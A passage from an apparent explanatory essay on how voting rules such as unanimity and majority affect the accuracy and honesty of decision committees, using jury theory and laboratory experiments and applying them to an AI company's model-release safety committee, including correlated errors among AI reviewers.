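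These findings depend on the failed procedure's output being unrelated to the truth, as a stuck program's is. Gunn and colleagues explain that if the failed procedure can still distinguish guilty from innocent a little, confidence falls for a while but recovers as more results arrive. In the seven-member example, the common judgement is still partly related to the truth, so a unanimous yes is some evidence of safety.

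### The Sanhedrin's rule

According to the Talmud, a defendant in a capital case went free if every judge of the Sanhedrin found him guilty. This ancient court tried such cases under Jewish law, usually with 23 judges. The passage fascinated the American judge Antonin Scalia, as Feldman recounts in a blog post for the *Times of Israel*. The medieval codifier Maimonides confirmed its plain meaning, which is so surprising that readers look for another interpretation. For a conviction, he required that some of the judges argue for the defendant and that a majority still find him guilty.

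Gunn and colleagues modelled this court with error rates estimated for modern juries, under which a judge votes to convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones. In a biased trial, each judge votes to convict 95% of the time regardless of guilt. If 1% of trials are biased and half of defendants are guilty, the chance of guilt is 59% after a unanimous vote to convict, compared with over 99% after a vote of 13 to 10. The gap is large because 23 independent judges would almost never all vote to convict, even if the defendant were guilty. Gunn and colleagues warn that the exact numbers are unlikely to be right, partly because real judges talk to each other.

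*When Consensus Acquits* (Dewan, 2026) treats acquitting after a unanimous vote to convict as a defence against rulers who control a court. In the model, the judges of a captured court always vote unanimously to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Once capture is likely enough, a single dissent makes a conviction more credible, because it shows that the judges were free to disagree. Even then, the rule is best only if the harm of a wrongful conviction, relative to that of a wrongful acquittal, falls within a certain range. Below that range, the court should convict whether the vote is unanimous or has a single dissent, and above it, the court should acquit in both cases.

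Kattwinkel and Winter (2024), in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, derive a similar rule even though their jurors have independent evidence. The jurors are keener to convict than the lawmaker. In their example, the lawmaker wants to convict only if at least five of nine jurors have evidence of guilt, while the jurors themselves require only three. If five votes convict, a juror whose evidence points to innocence can change the verdict only when exactly four others vote to convict. Four jurors with evidence of guilt are enough for this juror, who therefore also votes to convict. The lawmaker can make honest voting more attractive by acquitting when nearly everybody votes to convict, since a dishonest vote to convict might then cause an acquittal.

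On a safety committee, the equivalent would be product staff who are more eager than the company's board to release models. The result assumes that all members are equally eager, that the board knows how eager they are, and that it commits to the rule in advance. A company would rarely know enough to calculate the right upper limit.

Refusing a model because everybody approved it would be a bad rule for most safety reviews, because some models are plainly safe and competent reviewers should agree about them. If each of the seven members recognised such a model 99% of the time, they would all vote yes in 93% of cases. Members could also defeat the rule by arranging for one of them to vote no. Dewan accepts that the rule works only where something deters members from faking dissent, and argues that the Sanhedrin did this by having scribes write down each judge's reasons. The rule would not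 help against a chief executive who packed the committee with a reliable majority and let the minority object. Dewan gives Poland's Constitutional Tribunal after 2015 as an example of this kind of control.

A milder response that keeps most of the benefit is to have someone outside the committee check, after a unanimous yes, whether the members relied on the same test and whether that test would have detected a dangerous model. The testers could run it on a model they know is dangerous. If that model also passes, the seven votes are very weak evidence that the approved model is safe.

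### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems can read test logs much faster than people can, so a company may want to add several of them to its reviewers. Whether they add several independent opinions depends on how much their errors overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how hundreds of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answered multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

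Kim and colleagues compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a set of about 14,000 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

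They also had 20 models rate job applicants, and simulated employers who each interviewed the quarter of applicants that their model ranked highest. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interview. Some of this agreement may be legitimate, since a few applicants may have suited the job badly, but it shows that 20 automated reviewers can add little to the judgment of one.

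The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates the overlap. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who had never met would also pick the same ones fairly often. Mistakes in the answer key would also increase the measured overlap, because two good models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong. This might explain part of the higher agreement among accurate models. The measure is also hard to apply to a yes-or-no vote, where two reviewers who are both wrong always agree. A safety committee needs to know how often its AI reviewers miss the same danger, which these figures don't measure.

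The study applies more directly to companies that use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. If an AI company uses its previous model to review the safety tests of the next one, the reviewer may well overlook the same things as the new model. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and judged model against answers known to be correct.

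Using models from several companies helps, but perhaps not much. Among the 349 models, two from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies, but the average pair already agreed 30 points more often than chance would predict. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025), who used a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that pattern has continued as models have improved, today's AI reviewers are less independent than those of 2025.

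### Reducing shared error

The most effective remedy is to give members separate evidence. In the mixture, suppose the seven staff divide into two groups, each with its own team of testers. In the bad 10% of cases, the members of each group share one judgement, which is independent of the other group's. Under unanimity both groups must approve, so the share of dangerous models approved falls from 3.0% to 0.9%. With three groups it falls to 0.3%. The share of safe models approved drops only from 27% to 24%.

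Three groups would also restore the value of a unanimous vote. After seven yes votes, the odds of safety would be about 745 to 1 instead of 80 to 1, enough to justify approval at a cost ratio of 300. Enlarging the committee to twenty-one left false approvals unchanged. Using three groups requires no extra voters, but it does require two more teams of testers, who cost more than two more readers of the same report.

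Separate teams are not automatically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of doctors who each run their own test on a patient, but describes as implausible the idea that such evidence is ever completely independent. If both teams at the AI company use the same list of dangerous questions, both will miss any questions the list omits. A second team therefore adds most when it chooses its own methods and software and does not see the first team's results until it has finished. Recruiting the second team from outside the company may also help, since outsiders are less likely to share the company's assumptions about what a dangerous model looks like.

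Members can also write down their judgements before they discuss the case. Discussion gives each member more evidence, but it also gives them all the same evidence and can pressure them to conform. The Sanhedrin reduced this pressure in capital cases by having its junior judges speak first, before the most respected judge could sway them. Written judgements protect members of every rank from being swayed before they form their own view.

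If members write their views first and have to name the evidence that persuaded them, their answers can show how much the committee depends on a report that everybody has read. This cannot correct a mistake in the report, but when all seven members name the same test, the company can have another team repeat it by a different method before anybody votes.

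## How members vote when they know the rule

The calculations so far assume that members vote sincerely, whatever the rule. But members of a real committee know the rule, and someone who can stop a release with a single no may vote differently from someone whose no is only one vote of seven. Economists call this strategic voting. It can arise even when all the members want the same outcome, if each considers when their own vote will matter.

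### The vote that decides

Take the seven staff at the AI company again. Each misses 30% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 20% of safe ones, one model in ten is dangerous, and a false approval is 300 times as bad as a false rejection. The company requires unanimity. One member has seen something worrying in the reports. On that evidence alone the chance of danger is 28%, far above the 0.33% that the cost ratio allows, so a sincere member votes no. A strategic member reasons differently:

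1. If any of the other six votes no, the company will not release the model, whatever this member does.
2. The member's vote is therefore pivotal (it changes the decision) only if the other six all vote yes.
3. So the member should choose as if the other six had voted yes, however unlikely that seems.
4. If the others vote sincerely, six yes votes mean six signals of safety. Together with one signal of danger, they put the odds on safety at 925 to 1, or a 0.11% chance of danger.
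5. That is below the limit of 0.33%, so the member votes yes, against their own signal.

In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) brought this argument into the study of committees. They showed that sincere voting is in general not a Nash equilibrium, where no member could do better by changing only their own vote. Condorcet's theorem had assumed sincere voting, which seemed harmless because the members all want the right decision. Laslier and Weibull call this a major weakness of the classical result.

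Under majority rule, the same reasoning can push members the other way. With four required votes, a vote is pivotal when the other six split three to three. In that case, a member with a signal of safety must weigh four signals of safety against three of danger, which give odds of only 10.6 to 1. Those odds are far too low at a cost ratio of 300, so this member should vote no despite their own signal. Strategic members thus compensate for the rule, approving more readily when it is too strict for the stakes and less readily when it is too lax.

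When six votes are required, no member needs to compensate for the rule. A pivotal member who sees a signal of danger puts the odds of safety at 99 to 1 and votes no, while one who sees a signal of safety puts them at 925 to 1 and votes yes. Six was also the best number of required votes at this cost ratio, because a pivotal member makes the same comparison as the person who sets the threshold. If the members and the company share the same cost ratio, sincere voting is an equilibrium under the best rule and generally not under the others.

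### The equilibrium under unanimity

The seven members cannot all follow the five steps. If they all voted yes whatever they had seen, a yes vote would carry no information, and a worried member would have no reason to defer to the other six. In 1998, Feddersen and Pesendorfer worked out the equilibrium for members who cannot talk to one another before they vote.

The model has n members and assumes that a proposal has equal prior chances of being safe or dangerous. Each member receives a signal that is right with probability p, whether the proposal is safe or dangerous. Members approve only if the probability of safety is at least q = R/(1 + R), where R is the cost ratio. They therefore require a 50% probability of safety when R is 1 and 99% when R is 99.

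Suppose that members with a signal of safety always vote yes, and members with a signal of danger vote yes with probability s. A member then votes yes on a safe proposal with probability a and on a dangerous one with probability b, where

a = p + (1 − p)s and b = (1 − p) + ps.

A worried member will sometimes vote yes and sometimes no only if both choices are equally good. That requires the odds on safety, given the member's own signal and n − 1 yes votes from the others, to equal the odds the member demands:

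((1 − p)/p) × (a/b)ⁿ⁻¹ = q/(1 − q).

The first factor is the member's own bad signal and the second is the evidence in the others' votes. To solve for s, let X be the (n − 1)th root of (1 − q)(1 − p)/(qp). The equation then says that b/a = X, which gives

s = (pX − (1 − p)) / (p − (1 − p)X).

For six members with p = 0.7 and q = 50%, X is 0.844 and s is 0.65, so members who see a signal of danger still vote yes 65% of the time. Each member votes yes on 75.6% of dangerous proposals. All six vote yes, and the committee approves, on 18.6% of dangerous proposals and 51.5% of safe ones. If members voted sincerely, the committee would approve 0.07% of dangerous proposals and 11.8% of safe ones.

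When the rule requires four of the six votes, sincere voting is an equilibrium at these values, and the committee approves 7.0% of dangerous proposals and 74% of safe ones. Both figures are better than under the stricter rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's paradox is that the stricter rule approves more of the dangerous proposals it is meant to stop.

The members could also settle into a division of labour. Ali, Goeree and colleagues (2008), who tested the theory in the laboratory, point out that in the most efficient equilibrium two of the six follow their signals and the other four always vote to convict. The result is equally good if one member follows their signal and the other five always vote to convict, which leaves the decision to that one member. With even stakes and no discussion, six people under unanimity can therefore be right no more than 70% of the time, the same as any one of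 them deciding alone.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's survey *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999) compares rules for a jury of twelve with p = 0.8 and q = 90%. Under unanimity, according to the formula above, the jury convicts about 0.7% of innocent defendants and acquits about 65% of guilty ones. With a simple majority of seven, those figures fall to 0.4% and 2%. If one vote is enough to convict, there are no false convictions, because nobody votes to convict. A juror whose vote is pivotal has only their own signal to go on, and a guilty signal makes guilt 80% likely, which is less than the 90% the juror demands.

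### Large committees and graded evidence

Adding members does not rescue unanimity. At p = 0.7 and q = 50%, three members approve 14% of dangerous proposals and six approve 18.6%. As the committee grows without limit, the share approaches

[(1 − q)(1 − p)/(qp)] raised to the power p/(2p − 1),

which is 22.7% here, while the share of safe proposals rejected approaches 47%. Each added member gives the others one more yes vote to lean on, so they follow their own signals less. Under any rule that requires a fixed share of the votes short of all of them, such as two-thirds, Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that both errors disappear as the committee grows.

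Classifying evidence only as "safe" or "dangerous" is crude, because a test report may leave one reader slightly uneasy and convince another that the model is very dangerous. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, let signals vary continuously. In their equilibrium, each juror votes to convict if the evidence of guilt is stronger than a cut-off. When the rule requires more votes to convict, jurors lower the cut-off or leave it where it was, so the compensation that Feddersen and Pesendorfer described does not depend on having only two signals.

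The result about large committees also holds. Duggan and Martinelli prove that the rates of both errors approach zero as the jury grows under every rule except unanimity, provided that no juror can be arbitrarily sure of guilt or innocence, though their proof needs only a slightly weaker condition. In one of their examples, the error rates under unanimity do not depend on the size of the jury. With even stakes and one particular choice of numbers, a jury that must be unanimous convicts 25% of innocent defendants and 50% of guilty ones, the same as a juror deciding alone.

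The proviso matters for committees that look for hazards. Duggan and Martinelli's formulas imply that, after a unanimous yes from a very large committee, the odds on safety equal the cost ratio multiplied by the strength of the strongest warning a member could receive. A warning's strength is how many times more likely it is if the proposal is dangerous than if it is safe. If some warnings are close to conclusive, a member who receives one will vote no regardless of what the others think, and unanimity works as intended. In the seven-member example, at a cost ratio of 300, a warning would need a strength of about 11 to justify a no against six sincere yes votes, while an ordinary signal of danger has a strength of 3.5. A tester who has watched the model produce working instructions for a weapon has a warning much stronger than 11, but a member with a vague feeling about the reports probably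 does not.

### Catastrophic stakes

The six-member example assumes that a false approval is no worse than a false rejection, and even q = 90% treats it as only nine times as bad. These ratios suit a choice between investments better than a decision that could kill people. As q rises, a member with a signal of danger can take less and less reassurance from the other members' votes.

If the others vote sincerely, a worried member who is pivotal faces n − 1 signals of safety and one of danger. The bad signal cancels one of the good ones and leaves n − 2. The member should therefore vote no, and sincere voting is an equilibrium under unanimity, when

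(1 − q)/q ≤ ((1 − p)/p)ⁿ⁻².

For seven members with p = 0.7, this requires a q of about 98.6%, or a cost ratio of 69. Seven signals of safety give odds of 377 to 1, so if q is above about 99.7%, nobody should approve anything. Between those two values, unanimity is the best rule and the paradox disappears.

The range of cost ratios at which members vote sincerely under unanimity moves up when the committee is larger, its members are more accurate or dangerous proposals are rarer. In the AI company's case, the range is 925 to 8,630. For twelve members with p = 0.8 and equal priors, sincere voting requires a cost ratio above a million, which few real decisions reach. Members of a large, skilled committee can therefore have a reason to vote strategically even when the stakes are very high.

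The harm from doing so is small, though, if members really are that cautious. At q = 99% and p = 0.7, as a unanimous committee grows, the share of dangerous proposals it approves approaches 0.007% and the share of safe ones approaches 1.7%. The company is then in little danger but loses nearly all the benefits of release.

The outcome depends on the cost ratio that members act on, which may differ from the one in the company's policy. Staff whose bonuses depend on the launch, or who think the catastrophe is far-fetched, may weigh the two errors more evenly than the board does. The next table gives the AI company's equilibrium results if all seven members act on a ratio of 10 and if they all act on 300, assuming that members with the same signal vote the same way.

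| Required votes out of 7 | Dangerous models approved, ratio of 10 | Safe models approved, ratio of 10 | Dangerous models approved, ratio of 300 | Safe models approved, ratio of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (majority) | 12.6% | 96.7% | 0.08% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 85.4% | 0.92% | 46.0% |
| 6 | 6.9% | 74.5% | 0.38% | 57.7% |
| 7 (unanimity) | 11.9% | 58.0% | 0.10% | 25.0% |

If the members act on 300, unanimity is stricter than necessary but still works. The committee approves one dangerous model in a thousand, which is more than the one in 4,600 under sincere voting but fewer than when six votes are required. Majority rule is also very safe in this column, because the members no longer trust it. They vote yes on only about a quarter of their signals of safety, so the committee approves almost nothing.

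If they act on 10, unanimity approves nearly as many dangerous models as majority rule and blocks far more safe ones. Requiring a sixth and then a seventh vote increases both errors, because each member relies more on the others to have checked. If the true ratio is still 300, the average loss per model is 1.06 with five required votes and 3.94 under unanimity, compared with 0.90 for refusing every model without review. Refusing every model is better than using this committee with any number of required votes, and unanimity is the worst of the four choices.

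These seven people approve fewer dangerous models under unanimity than under a six-vote rule if the ratio is above about 110, and more if it is below. A company that cannot tell whether its staff's ratio is above or below that level takes the biggest gamble by requiring unanimity, which approves 0.10% of dangerous models in one case in the table and 11.9% in the other. With five required votes, the figures are 0.92% and 3.1%.

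Strategic members can also go wrong by trusting one another too much. The odds of 925 to 1 are correct only if the other six members judge independently. If those six share a single judgement based on the same test report, their votes provide only as much evidence as one signal of safety, and the odds are about 7 to 1. A member who reasons carefully about when a vote matters, but forgets that colleagues read the same report, will approve models that should be rejected even at a cost ratio of 10.

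### Experiments with three and six jurors

Few committee members probably solve for s before they vote. Some may do something similar by instinct, for example when they think that six colleagues can't all have missed a problem. Others may vote no because they would feel responsible for a disaster they had approved, whether or not their vote decided it. Studying real juries cannot settle the matter because, as Ali and colleagues explain, the predictions depend on exact values that nobody can observe in a trial, and jurors vote behind closed doors.

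*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) therefore tested jury voting in a laboratory. It varied the group size (three or six), the rule (majority or unanimity) and whether members took a non-binding straw vote first. In the version without a straw vote, each member received a private signal that was right 70% of the time and voted without knowing how the others voted. Everybody in the group earned 50 cents if the group's decision was correct and 5 cents if it was wrong, so the two errors were equally costly and q was 50%.

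The unanimity sessions without a straw vote used 48 people at the California Institute of Technology, who each served on 15 juries with a new group every time. Ali and colleagues give the results beside the predictions:

| Under unanimity | Three members, predicted | Three members, observed | Six members, predicted | Six members, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes to convict after an innocent signal | 31% | 36% | 65% | 48% |
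| Votes to convict after a guilty signal | 100% | 95% | 100% | 90% |
| Innocent defendants convicted | 14% | 19% | 19% | 3% |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 50% | 53% | 48% | 73% |

People voted strategically. More than a third of the votes cast after an innocent signal were for conviction. This share rose with group size, as the theory predicts, but in groups of six it was lower than predicted.

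The groups' decisions departed from the theory much more than the individual votes did. With three members, the theory predicts more false convictions under majority rule (22%) than under unanimity (14%). With six, it predicts fewer under majority rule (7%) than under unanimity (19%), and this reversal is the paradox. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey did not find it. Their groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. The evidence from the six-member groups is thin, since they judged only 34 innocent defendants under unanimity, but they convicted just one, which would rarely happen if the true rate were 19%.

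They explain the gap with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose the better option more often than the worse one, make more mistakes when the payoffs are close, and expect others to make mistakes too. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit is enough to prevent a conviction. If six members each fail to cast an intended vote to convict 10% of the time, they will convict together only 53% of the time. Members with innocent signals also voted to convict less often than predicted, which lowered the conviction rate further. The voting rates in the table imply that six members would convict an innocent defendant about 5% of the time, close to the 3% observed.

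With six members under majority rule, lapses instead increase false convictions, because a few stray votes to convict can create a majority that the evidence alone would not have produced. If one vote in ten went astray in each direction, the false conviction rate would rise from 7% to about 11%.

Unanimity protected innocent defendants in the laboratory, but much of the protection came from jurors who mistakenly voted against their own interest. It also blocked correct convictions, and nearly three-quarters of the guilty went free. A company whose risk committee relied on such mistakes would lose some of its protection as members voted more carefully, unless they also became more cautious about the harm.

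Ali and colleagues checked whether the earlier results depended on using strangers who met only once. Unlike a jury, a company's release committee meets repeatedly and can develop habits. At the University of California, Los Angeles, they kept the same people together for 30 decisions, with signals that were right two-thirds of the time. In groups of six, members who received an innocent signal voted to convict 52% of the time, compared with 48% in the earlier study. These groups convicted about 1% of innocent defendants and 27% of guilty ones, the same low figure as before. The results were similar even though the new study also used a different university, new software and higher pay. Ali and colleagues did not test whether the small differences were statistically significant, because a group's successive decisions are not independent.

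### Voting in turn

Many committees vote aloud, one member after another, so later voters know how earlier ones voted. Under unanimity, this makes essentially no difference to the equilibria, as Dekel and Piccione proved in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (2000). A strategic member who votes fifth and has heard four yes votes has learned nothing useful, having already assumed that everybody else would vote yes. If somebody has voted no, the fifth vote no longer matters.

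In experiments, people vote differently when they can hear other members' votes. In Ali and colleagues' six-member groups, the false conviction rate was 13% when members voted in turn, compared with 1% to 3% when they voted at the same time. The researchers report that later voters whose own signals pointed to innocence often copied those who had already voted to convict.

In *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts*, Anderson, Holt and colleagues (2022) used juries of twelve. A die roll selected one of two cups, one standing for guilt and the other for innocence. Each cup held three balls of its own colour and one of the other cup's colour. Each juror privately drew a ball from the selected cup, then voted on which cup it was. A correct verdict paid $4, a false acquittal $2 and a false conviction nothing, so a false conviction cost twice as much as a false acquittal.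 Some juries needed all twelve votes to convict and others needed ten.

In theory, unanimity should have produced more of both errors than the ten-vote rule. The equations give 6% of the innocent convicted and 58% of the guilty acquitted under unanimity, compared with 4% and 27% under the ten-vote rule. Anderson and colleagues print 73% instead of 27%, but 73% is the share of the guilty who would be convicted.

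| Rule and procedure | Votes to convict after an innocent signal | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve votes, all at once | 19% (72% predicted) | 0 of 39 | 0 of 21 |
| Twelve votes, in turn | 56% (72% predicted) | 4 of 48 | 17 of 52 |
| Ten votes, all at once | 15% (39% predicted) | 0 of 28 | 2 of 32 |
| Ten votes, in turn | 35% (39% predicted) | 7 of 46 | 36 of 54 |

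When all twelve jurors voted at once under unanimity, they showed little sign of voting strategically. They voted to convict after 19% of innocent signals, but they also voted to acquit after 22% of guilty ones, which looks more like error than calculation. None of the sixty juries convicted an innocent defendant, but only because they acquitted everyone.

Voting in turn brought the individual votes much closer to the theory, even though the theory says the order should not matter. The likely reason is simple: members voting aloud hear the earlier yes votes, while in a secret ballot they have to imagine eleven yes votes and work out what they would imply. *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, by Piccione and Rubinstein, reports a related weakness, which is that people do not recognise that two weak signs of a rare event amount to strong evidence of it. If 1% of models are dangerous and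 a certain warning is ten times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, one warning raises the chance of danger to 9%, but two independent warnings raise it to 50%. People who miss this will also have trouble working out what imagined votes imply.

Some jurors who voted in turn kept to their own signal even when the earlier votes were strong enough to outweigh it. Among jurors with an innocent signal in that position, 18 of 105 did so under unanimity, while the other 87 voted to convict. Under the ten-vote rule, 50 of 137 kept to their signal. Jurors were also 11 to 14 percentage points less likely to vote for conviction after a round in which their jury had convicted an innocent defendant.

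Voting in turn could still go badly wrong. One jury of twelve convicted unanimously although eight of its members, including the first four to vote, had drawn innocent signals. Together, the twelve signals made innocence 81 times as likely as guilt, which no one could have learned from the tally alone.

In both laboratories, juries that required unanimity made fewer false convictions when members voted all at once than when they voted in turn. A company that requires unanimity and worries mainly about false approvals should collect written votes before any member hears another's, and accept that it will release fewer safe models. It is uncertain how far this advice applies to catastrophic decisions, because the jurors played for a few dollars at a cost ratio of one or two and could not talk to one another. Coughlan (2000) argued that when members with similar aims can share their evidence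 before the vote, they largely lose the incentive to vote against it.

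## How the rule changes discussion before the vote

Most committees talk before they vote, but the members in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model cannot. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007), Feddersen acknowledges this limitation and adds that if people talked first, the voting rule wouldn't matter, because nobody would have private information left. That holds only if members are honest with one another, and the voting rule can affect whether they are.

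### Straw polls and second hearings

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds two features of real trials to the model: jurors can communicate, and a jury that cannot agree causes a mistrial. With either addition, honest voting under unanimity is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and Coughlan finds that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) describes communication as a straw poll in which members vote privately and see only the total before the binding vote. Suppose that the seven staff at the AI company hold such a poll, and that all of them consider a false approval 300 times as bad as a false rejection. They should then release a model only if at least six of their seven signals point to safety. If the poll shows six, all seven vote to release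 the model, including the member whose own signal was bad. If it shows five, everybody wants to refuse. Nobody gains by lying in the poll, because a lie could only change the decision to one that the liar thinks is worse.

Once members can talk, the committee approves 0.38% of dangerous models and 57.7% of safe ones, whether its charter requires four votes or seven. The result now depends on the members' own cost ratio instead of the voting rule. This works well if they are as cautious as the company's board would like, but unanimity gives no protection if all of them are too bold. If all seven act on a ratio of 10, for example, they will vote unanimously to release any model with at least four signals of safety, including 12.6% of the dangerous ones.

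A jury must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and a split vote leads to a mistrial. If a seven-member committee follows the same rule and holds a new hearing after a split vote, a mistaken no only delays a safe model instead of blocking it for good, so a worried member has less reason to fear raising a false alarm. A dishonest yes also becomes riskier, because it prevents a correct refusal when the other six members vote no. A committee that treats every split vote as a refusal gets neither benefit.

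### When members weigh the risks differently

Coughlan's straw poll relies on members who would all make the same decision if they had the same evidence. Austen-Smith and Feddersen drop that assumption. In their example, adapted here to a release decision, two of three reviewers are cautious and would release a model only if all three signals pointed to safety. The third is bold and would release it if at least one did.

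Suppose that release requires unanimity and the bold reviewer has seen a signal of danger. This reviewer's report can affect the decision only if both of the cautious reviewers have seen signals of safety, since otherwise they will refuse anyway. Two of the three signals would then favour safety, which is more than the bold reviewer needs to approve. So the bold reviewer reports that the tests looked fine, the other two believe it, and all three approve a model that the two cautious reviewers would have refused if they had known about the signal of danger.

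Unanimity makes this lie safe for the bold reviewer, who can still vote no and stop the release if the others turn out to have seen signals of danger too. When two votes out of three are enough, the lie is no longer safe, provided that the reviewers don't know who is bold. The other two might also be bold, and might both have seen signals of danger. All three would then want to refuse, but after hearing one false report of safety, the other two would vote to release, and the liar could not stop them.

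Austen-Smith and Feddersen work out when this risk is large enough to keep people honest. Let c be the chance that any other reviewer is cautious, and let each signal be right with probability p. A bold reviewer who has seen a signal of danger tells the truth under majority rule if

((1 − c)/c)² ≥ p(1 − p)/(p³ + (1 − p)³).

A cautious reviewer is tempted instead to hide a signal of safety, and tells the truth if the same condition holds with c and 1 − c exchanged. Both kinds of reviewer are honest only when c is between 43% and 57% if signals are right 70% of the time, or between 26% and 74% if signals are right 90% of the time. So in this example, majority rule allows complete honesty only if the evidence is good or the reviewers are quite unsure of one another's attitudes.

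The general theorem shows that members cannot all be fully honest in equilibrium under unanimity if nobody can check their claims and they might ever disagree about what a given body of evidence justifies. Whenever unanimity does allow full honesty, every other rule does too.

Under unanimity, one no vote is enough to refuse approval, so a member who wants to refuse has no need to exaggerate the risk. A member who wants approval but knows of bad news does have a reason to mislead the others, which is a serious problem for a safety committee.

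Austen-Smith and Feddersen also conclude that declarations of interest can make discussion less honest under majority rule. If members must announce their leanings before they discuss the evidence, everyone learns who is bold, and the uncertainty that kept people honest disappears. *Deliberation with Evidence* (Mathis, 2011) reverses both results by letting members prove what they have seen. Unanimity is then the only rule that always leads to full disclosure, probably because a cautious member can refuse to vote yes until the proof arrives and can treat missing proof as bad news. Uncertainty about members' preferences then generally hinders disclosure.

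The disagreement between these papers comes down to whether members want the same thing and whether anyone can check what they say. A company can make some statements easier to check. For example, it can require a reviewer who reports that the model refused to help with a biological weapon to attach the transcripts, which makes a false report hard to make. A general impression from a conversation with a tester is much harder to verify, so the pessimistic theorem is more likely to apply to it.

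### Experiments with messages and chat

People in laboratory experiments are more honest than theory predicts. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, had groups decide by simple majority, by two-thirds and by unanimity, with and without free chat before the vote. Some groups had shared interests and others had conflicting ones. Without chat, the three rules produced clearly different results, as the theory of strategic voting predicts. With chat, the differences shrank and decisions improved under every rule. Breitmoser and Valasek (2017), in *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, note that members mostly told the truth even when their interests conflicted and theory predicted that they would lie.

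Breitmoser and Valasek then tested a motive that the earlier experiments had left out. Members of real committees often care how they themselves voted, whatever the committee decides. One of their examples is an expert advising the US Food and Drug Administration, who may want to avoid blame for approving a drug that turns out to have severe side effects. Under majority rule, this expert can help get the drug approved and still avoid blame by telling colleagues that the evidence looks good and then voting no. This doesn't work under unanimity, because the drug can't be approved unless the expert also votes yes.

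Breitmoser and Valasek compared majority rule with unanimity in an experiment. Each participant received a weak private signal, sent the group a message that could be true or false, and then voted. Everybody gained equally if the group chose correctly, and those who voted for one particular option received a bonus whatever the group chose. The experiment tested two sizes of bonus. Breitmoser and Valasek classified 20% to 26% of participants as free-riders under majority rule and estimated that there were none under unanimity. The free-riders tended to misreport their signal to steer the others while collecting the bonus themselves. Under unanimity, participants also told the truth more often, paid more attention to one another's messages and made better decisions. Earlier experiments with discussion had found either no difference between the rules or worse results under unanimity.

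Unanimity's advantage depends on which vote earns the reward. It removed free-riding because the group could choose the less popular option only if every member gave up the bonus for voting the popular way. At an AI company eager to launch, the popular vote is probably yes. Refusing is unpopular and takes only one no vote, so each worried member would prefer that somebody else cast it.

Suppose discussion has convinced all seven members that a model is dangerous. By voting no, each would lose some goodwill and perhaps a bonus, a loss worth a tenth of what they would gain from stopping the release. If they all behave alike, then in equilibrium each votes yes 68% of the time, because the chance that the other six all vote yes is then a tenth. So 6.8% of the time, all seven vote yes and release a model they all wanted to stop. Any one of them would have refused it if deciding alone. Majority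 rule would not help, since at least four members would then have to vote no and accept that loss.

### Mock juries under three rules

American courts had to guess how a voting rule affects discussion before anyone had studied the question properly. In 1972 the Supreme Court upheld criminal convictions that up to three of twelve jurors had opposed. Justice White, writing for the majority, expected jurors to keep listening to dissenters whose votes they no longer needed, while Justice Douglas, dissenting, expected serious debate to end once enough jurors agreed.

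The US Supreme Court reversed its position in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), which held that a state needs a unanimous jury to convict anyone of a serious crime. According to Povilonis (2026), an article in the *North Carolina Law Review*, 49 states also require unanimity to acquit, and Oregon appears to be the exception. Scotland has moved less far toward unanimity. A law passed in 2025 raised the number of votes its fifteen-person juries need to convict from eight to ten.

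Hastie, Penrod and Pennington tested the justices' guesses in *Inside the Jury* (1983). They divided 828 people from Massachusetts jury pools into 69 juries of twelve and showed each jury a three-hour film of a re-enacted murder trial. The defendant had stabbed a man outside a bar and claimed self-defence. A third of the juries needed twelve votes for a verdict, a third ten and a third eight. Saltzburg's review of the book, *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science* (1985), reproduces the results.

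| | 12 of 12 votes | 10 of 12 votes | 8 of 12 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree murder | 0 juries | 5 juries | 1 jury |
| Second-degree murder | 13 juries | 13 juries | 13 juries |
| Manslaughter | 7 juries | 5 juries | 8 juries |
| No verdict | 3 juries | 0 juries | 1 jury |
| Average length of discussion | 138 minutes | 103 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Average number of jurors outvoted | 0 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

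Douglas's guess was closer to what happened. Juries that had to be unanimous talked for almost twice as long as those that needed eight votes. Juries that did not need unanimity tended to vote earlier, and their jurors in small factions were less likely to speak. Moss (1984), in *Book Review*, reports that Hastie and colleagues also found the juries that did not need unanimity more combative, perhaps because a large faction could get the votes it needed without answering every objection.

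The extra time also changed some results. Under an eight-vote rule, the unanimous juries could have stopped deliberating once one side had eight jurors. A quarter of their spoken corrections of errors and 27% of their requests for further instructions from the judge came after that point. In more than 30% of these juries, the final verdict was not the one the eight had favoured.

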